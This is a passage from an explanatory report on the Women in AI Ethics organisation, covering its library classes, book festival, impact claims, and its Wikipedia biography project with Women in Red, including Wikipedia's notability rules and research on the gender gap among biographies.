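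Public libraries were good partners because people trust them and they reach residents who would never hear of an AI ethics summit. The online format was less suited to some of the people Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) most wanted to help. WAIE said that more than 44 million American households lacked high-speed internet. Libraries can lend people a computer and a connection, but WAIE does not say whether anyone took the classes that way.

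Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) hoped to expand to more libraries, and it still advertised free library classes on its home page in May 2026. It has not published how many classes it has taught or how many people came, and it has named no partners beyond the first two libraries.

### Books, newsletters and WAIE+

Books have been part of WAIE's programme for years. In 2020 Lighthouse3 ran monthly Twitter chats. The early ones covered subjects such as deepfakes, and later ones often featured authors, including Virginia Eubanks, who wrote *Automating Inequality*, and Noble. Lighthouse3 also sent a weekly newsletter and was still publishing excerpts from it in April 2022.

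The format returned on 28 March 2025 as a seven-hour online book festival. The philosopher Shannon Vallor discussed her book *The AI Mirror*, in which she argues that today's AI reproduces the past rather than opening up new futures. Women in AI Ethics' *AI Ethics Book Festival* (2025) also lists sessions on Helen Nissenbaum's *Obfuscation*, a guide to protecting privacy, and on Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, which the Twitter chat had covered almost five years earlier. Women in AI Ethics' Substack newsletter post *The AI Mirror* includes a video recording of Vallor's talk.

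Women in AI Ethics listed the festival in its calendar as a "reading circle". The name suggests a small reading group, but the festival was a day of author talks, which is closer to a conference. The same month's calendar included a webinar on race, gender and labour.

The website's menu also lists "WAIE+" without a description. The name suggests a membership scheme, but Women in AI Ethics does not appear to have explained publicly what WAIE+ offers or who can join.

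### What the totals and testimonials show

WAIE reports more than 30 events and 3,000 participants between 2018 and 2023, or roughly 100 participants per event. These figures measure the programme's output, not its effects. The participant figure probably counts attendances, so someone who came to ten events would be counted ten times, and the number of different people could be far below 3,000.

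The impact report also gives two totals for speakers, "over 60" in Shah-Dand's opening letter and "100+ Speakers + Panelists" on a later page. The higher total is right, since the report lists about 125 speakers by name and WAIE calls that list partial. The lower figure may be out of date.

WAIE relies mainly on testimonials to show how its programmes affected participants. One person who attended an online event wrote that it was nice "to really feel the sense of community" despite the format. Volha Litvinets, a mentee, called the mentoring programme "an absolute game changer". These comments show that some people enjoyed the events and felt welcome, which matters in a field where many work alone, but WAIE chose which ones to print, so it is unclear how common the feeling was. Litvinets also volunteered for WAIE and led its work on Wikipedia, so she may have got more out of the community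 than someone who attended a single online event.

A testimonial also can't show what would have happened without the programme. People who sign up for mentoring are already looking for a way forward, and some would have found a new job without it. WAIE could have asked mentees a year later what they were doing and compared them with applicants still waiting for a mentor. The library classes would be easier to check. One participant planned to use what they had learned in decisions about privacy, and the organisers could have messaged them three months later to ask whether they had changed any settings.

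## Making women visible: Wikipedia, career stories and public credit

Many people look for experts on Google instead of in a directory, and a search for a woman's name usually brings up her Wikipedia article if she has one. An article can help her reach people who have never heard of WAIE, but it is harder to get than anything WAIE can give her itself.

An entry in the directory helps people find a woman, and a place on the 100 list is an honour. A Wikipedia article requires notability, which depends on how much other people have already published about her. The physicist Donna Strickland helped invent a technique used in high-powered lasers, but she had no Wikipedia article when she won the Nobel Prize in 2018, although the two men who shared the prize with her did.

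Women in AI Ethics describes the problem on its home page as the "erasure" of contributions by women and non-binary people. Erasure is a stronger charge than neglect because it implies that someone removed credit they already had. On Wikipedia this can happen literally. A volunteer created an article on Strickland on 7 March 2014, another editor flagged it for deletion in under six minutes, and it was deleted soon afterwards.

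### The Women in Red project

Women in Red is a volunteer project that writes Wikipedia's missing articles about women. Roger Bamkin and Rosie Stephenson-Goodknight started it at a Wikipedia conference in Mexico City in July 2015. The name comes from the red links that mark articles nobody has written yet. Its volunteers also hold edit-a-thons, day-long events where experienced editors teach newcomers.

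WAIE's page within the project lists women in AI ethics who lack an article, with instructions for volunteers to find about three independent sources for each woman and guidance on writing the biography. Finding the sources first is sensible because volunteers can then tell whether an article is likely to be kept before writing it.

By WAIE's count, 31% of the women on the then-current 100 list had Wikipedia articles. The page marks 15 biographies as created and two as improved. The new biographies could have raised the share to 46% at most, if all 15 were about women on that list. WAIE has since published more lists, made up mostly of new names. Its seven editions have about 700 places, of which 15 articles would cover roughly 2%.

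Catherine, a volunteer and a leader of the project, wrote nine of WAIE's 15 Wikipedia articles between March 2021 and January 2022, according to the list on her profile page, *User:Catyeo18*. The last article on the list is about Tess Posner, a former head of the education charity AI4ALL. If nobody took over from Catherine, the project probably slowed down a great deal after January 2022.

She credits a user called HessieJones as a collaborator on eight of the articles, the biographies of Posner, Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane, Virginia Eubanks, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, Kanta Dihal, Kay Firth-Butterfield and Margot Kaminski. All eight were still on Wikipedia in 2026, so deletion does not seem to have been the main problem holding the project back.

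### Notability and the women the press overlooked

A subject is notable on Wikipedia if reliable, independent sources have covered it in significant detail. A woman's own website and her employer's don't count. A newspaper profile does, but a single quotation from her in an article about something else normally doesn't.

This rule disadvantages WAIE's candidates. A woman whom journalists have ignored has nothing to cite, so she can't have an article that might bring her to their attention. WAIE says the 100 list is meant to recognise talented women, "especially the hidden figures in this space". If the committee gets better at finding them, fewer of its choices will qualify for Wikipedia. A fall in the 31% figure could therefore be a good sign, since it might mean that the committee was finding people nobody had written about.

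The biographies that volunteers did write fit this pattern. Eubanks had already written an award-winning book, *Automating Inequality*, and MIT Technology Review and Forbes have both named Raji among the world's top young innovators. Both women deserved articles, but they were not the hardest cases. Popularity does not replace coverage either. Catyeo18 also wrote an article about Kkatamina, who she said held the record as the most subscribed female streamer on Twitch, but it has since been returned to draft.

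Wikipedia has good reasons for the rule. Its editors are mostly anonymous volunteers who cannot call a stranger's former colleagues to check what she says about herself. Without independent sources, they would have to take her word for it, and the encyclopedia would fill up with advertisements. The rule also protects people who do not want an article. Editors disagree about how strictly to apply it. "Deletionists" think obscure articles weaken the encyclopedia, while "inclusionists" see little harm in them because the site has almost unlimited space.

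Wikipedia also accepts a scholar whose research has been influential, even if the press has never mentioned her. Among WAIE's honourees, this mainly helps the professors. A labour organiser or a campaigner against facial recognition still needs press coverage, so this rule favours the credentials that WAIE thinks people rely on too much.

WAIE could do more about this by helping women get press coverage than by recruiting more Wikipedia editors. Journalists made more contacts through gage than any other group, and a reporter who asks a woman for comment may later write a profile of her. This is slow and uncertain, but a Wikipedia article based on two good profiles will be much easier to defend than one based on a conference biography.

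### Latifa Al-Abdulkarim

Latifa Al-Abdulkarim is a computer scientist at King Saud University in Riyadh who applies AI to law. In 2016 she and her doctoral supervisors, Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, published ANGELIC, a method for turning the reasoning in past legal cases into a program that predicts how a court will decide new ones. She has advised the Saudi government on AI and is a member of the Shura Council, the country's consultative assembly.

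She was on WAIE's 2020 list, and Catyeo18 and HessieJones wrote her Wikipedia article in April 2021. Its opening paragraph mentions her place on the 100 list and her inclusion in a Forbes article about women "defining the 21st century AI movement". WAIE gave her the first of these honours and also organised the project that produced the Wikipedia article.

Under Wikipedia's definition, the honour is an independent source because its subject, Al-Abdulkarim, does not run WAIE. But a name on a list of 100 gives almost no information about her, so it can hardly be significant coverage. An organiser who finds her in WAIE's directory and then looks her up on Wikipedia might also think that two sources agree about her, when on this point both rely on WAIE.

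Her article does not depend on the honour. It has ten references, and WAIE's hall of fame is only one of them. Several others are weak as evidence of notability, such as profiles on the websites of UNESCO and the World Economic Forum, which she has worked with, and a paper she co-wrote. That leaves about three that could count as independent coverage:

- The Forbes article, though an outside contributor wrote it, and Wikipedia's editors tend to distrust Forbes contributors because the magazine does little to check their work.
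- An article on the website About Her about Saudi women in AI.
- A piece on AI researchers around the world from TryEngineering, an education site run by IEEE.

This matches the number WAIE asks for, but all three are about groups of people, and a strict editor could object that none covers her in enough depth. Her seat on the Shura Council is probably a better argument. Wikipedia normally presumes that members of national legislatures are notable, though editors could disagree about whether an appointed, advisory body qualifies. Her research might be enough on its own.

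The honour would matter much more for a woman whose only other source was her employer's announcement of it. Both sources would then depend on the same committee decision, and Wikipedia's editors would be right to want more evidence.

The authors' connections also raise the question of conflicts of interest. The account HessieJones presumably belongs to Hessie Jones, who was on WAIE's first list and later joined its selection committee. Being honoured by the same organisation is a fairly weak link to the people she wrote about, and she helped with these articles before she sat on any of the committees she is known to have joined. Still, Wikipedia expects editors to disclose conflicts of interest. Catyeo18's own notes recommend that editors with a conflict use Articles for Creation, where another editor reviews the draft before publication.

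The article on Firth-Butterfield now has a notice warning that a major contributor appears to have a close connection with her. The notice does not name the contributor, who may not be from WAIE. But it may still make readers trust the article less, which would undermine the purpose of writing it.

### Research on Wikipedia's gender gap

Less than 19% of the more than 1.5 million biographies on English-language Wikipedia were about women when the sociologist Francesca Tripodi (2021) studied it for *Ms. Categorized*. To find out whether editors also treated existing biographies of women differently, she spent hundreds of hours at 15 edit-a-thons and interviewed 23 established editors and 10 new ones. She then collected the records of 22,174 biographies that editors had nominated for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020.

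When someone nominates a biography for deletion, Wikipedia editors discuss it and decide whether to keep it, delete it or merge it into another article. If they keep it, they have agreed that the person is notable, and Tripodi counts the nomination as a mistake. She can then compare how often editors wrongly nominate women and men without judging anyone's achievements herself. She found that women who met Wikipedia's criteria were more likely than men to be considered non-notable and nominated for deletion.

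There are two reasons for caution. Tripodi compares women's share of nominations for deletion with their share of all biographies, but new articles are probably nominated more often than old ones, and many articles about women are new because of campaigns such as Women in Red. A decision to keep an article also doesn't prove that the nomination was unreasonable when it was made, because volunteers may have added better sources during the discussion. Neither point explains away the complaints of the Women in Red editors she interviewed, who said they constantly had to go back and defend finished articles.

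Her finding is compatible with an earlier study by Julia Adams and colleagues (2019), who looked at about 6,323 deletion discussions and found that articles about women academics were no more likely to be deleted. Editors may nominate more articles about women who deserve one and then decide to keep them, which would keep the articles on Wikipedia but make more work for the people defending them. WAIE's project relies heavily on one writer, so a few such discussions could take up the time needed for another biography.

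Tripodi's account of the edit-a-thons is just as relevant to WAIE. At one event, about 15 volunteers had a list of 22 women scientists without articles, and a library had collected books and archive material about them. Many newcomers to these events hoped to add hundreds of women and were dismayed to spend a whole day on part of one article. Only one of those she interviewed could remember her login details a few days later. None had set up alerts for changes to the article she had worked on, so they would not have known if someone tried to delete it. Training a few people who keep editing would probably achieve more for WAIE than holding a large one-off event.

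An article also needs links from other articles. Tripodi cites research showing that women's biographies have fewer links to the rest of Wikipedia, which makes them harder to come across and less likely to attract editors who would improve them. Catyeo18 seems to have known this, because her notes include a tool for finding places to add links. In the month she wrote about Al-Abdulkarim, she also created an article on Atkinson, so each article had an obvious page to link to.

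The overall gap is closing slowly. Women's share of English-language biographies was about 15% when Women in Red began in July 2015 and reached 20% by December 2024. At that rate, it would take more than fifty years to reach half. Half may not be the right target, though, because the encyclopedia covers centuries when women could not hold most of the positions that made people famous.

Progress can be much faster in a single field. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar reported in 2026 that among biology professors at leading American research universities, men were more likely than women to have a Wikipedia article in 2018, but by 2022 women were more likely to have one. Volunteers affiliated with Women in Red had written nearly half of the women's biographies. This is encouraging for WAIE, whose field is also small. But biology professors have long publication records and can qualify for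 an article through their research, which many people in AI ethics cannot do.

### Career stories and the timeline

WAIE has more control over what it publishes itself. Its "I am the future of AI" campaign, which began in 2022, presents the careers of women and non-binary people in the field. By June 2023 it had produced more than 40 stories, about four a month. The campaign continued after that, and on 1 May 2024 WAIE published the story of Alva Markelius, a researcher who started out as an activist.

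Stories like hers are useful to people who assume that a career in AI has to begin with a computer science degree. They could also help an organiser choose between two names in the directory, because they explain how each woman came to study a problem and what she did about it, which a job title doesn't show.

The campaign can give too cheerful a picture, because people who found a place in the field are easier to interview than people who gave up. A newcomer would also benefit from reading about someone who left because she could not get funding. The stories are unlikely to help anyone get a Wikipedia article, since they consist largely of what the women say about themselves.

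In 2024 WAIE also published a timeline of women's contributions to AI ethics. The timeline records what people did and when, which is a different kind of credit from the 100 list. A journalist writing about biased facial analysis, for example, could use a good timeline to find the women who studied it early on. But a timeline limited to women cannot establish who was first, because it leaves out the men who worked on the same problems.

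### What recognition did for the women honoured

Renée Sieber, a professor at McGill University, learned that she was on the 2025 list when she returned from the AI Action Summit in Paris. She told the university that being listed opened her up to "people who can be siloed in other fields like computer science". This is a plausible benefit for someone outside computer science, and more specific than those most honourees mention. But she had only just heard the news, so she was presumably describing what she expected.

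Buse Çetin had not expected to make the 2020 list. The benefit to her was probably encouragement, which may matter a good deal to someone who doubts that she belongs in the field. Encouragement is almost impossible to measure, and neither woman mentioned a job or an invitation that came from the list.

Publicity from employers is easier to document. The University of Exeter congratulated Sabina Leonelli, a professor there, in a three-sentence notice, *IDSAI Theme Lead included on the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics"* (2020). Northeastern, McGill, CHAI and the law firm Hausfeld published similar notices about their staff. Strangers may look a woman up on her employer's website, and her managers may take more interest in her work once the communications office has praised it.

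This benefit goes mostly to women with such an employer. An independent campaigner has no communications office, and she probably needs the attention more than a professor does. WAIE could make up for some of this by giving priority in its career stories to honourees whom nobody else has publicised.

### Whether gender should matter

Some people object to the whole approach because they think an expert's gender has nothing to do with her expertise. A woman who has spent ten years on privacy law may want to be invited for what she knows, and may dislike the suspicion that the organiser needed a woman on the panel. Lists of women can encourage that suspicion. Tripodi makes a related point about Wikipedia, where phrases such as "first female mayor" imply that a notable person is a man unless somebody says otherwise. The title "100 Brilliant Women" arguably implies the same.

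Women in AI Ethics replies that the shortage of women in technology perpetuates stereotypes and shows up as bias in AI systems. This is a reason to want more women in the field, but it doesn't answer the privacy lawyer, whose analysis of a statute is no better or worse because she is a woman. WAIE's founding argument is a better answer. Gender may be irrelevant to the quality of someone's work and still affect who hears about it. If organisers keep asking the same men, someone who wants the best speaker has reason to look deliberately for the women they missed, and can then judge them by the same standard as everyone else.

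Women in Red's volunteers use gender to decide which article to write next, but each article has to meet the same notability rule as one about a man. The article on Al-Abdulkarim introduces her as a Saudi Arabian computer scientist and describes her research on law, and most of it would read the same if she were a man. The article on Fatmah Baothman, who was also on the 2020 list, introduces her as the first woman in the Middle East with a PhD in artificial intelligence. Her gender is part of that achievement, so leaving it out would make the article less informative.
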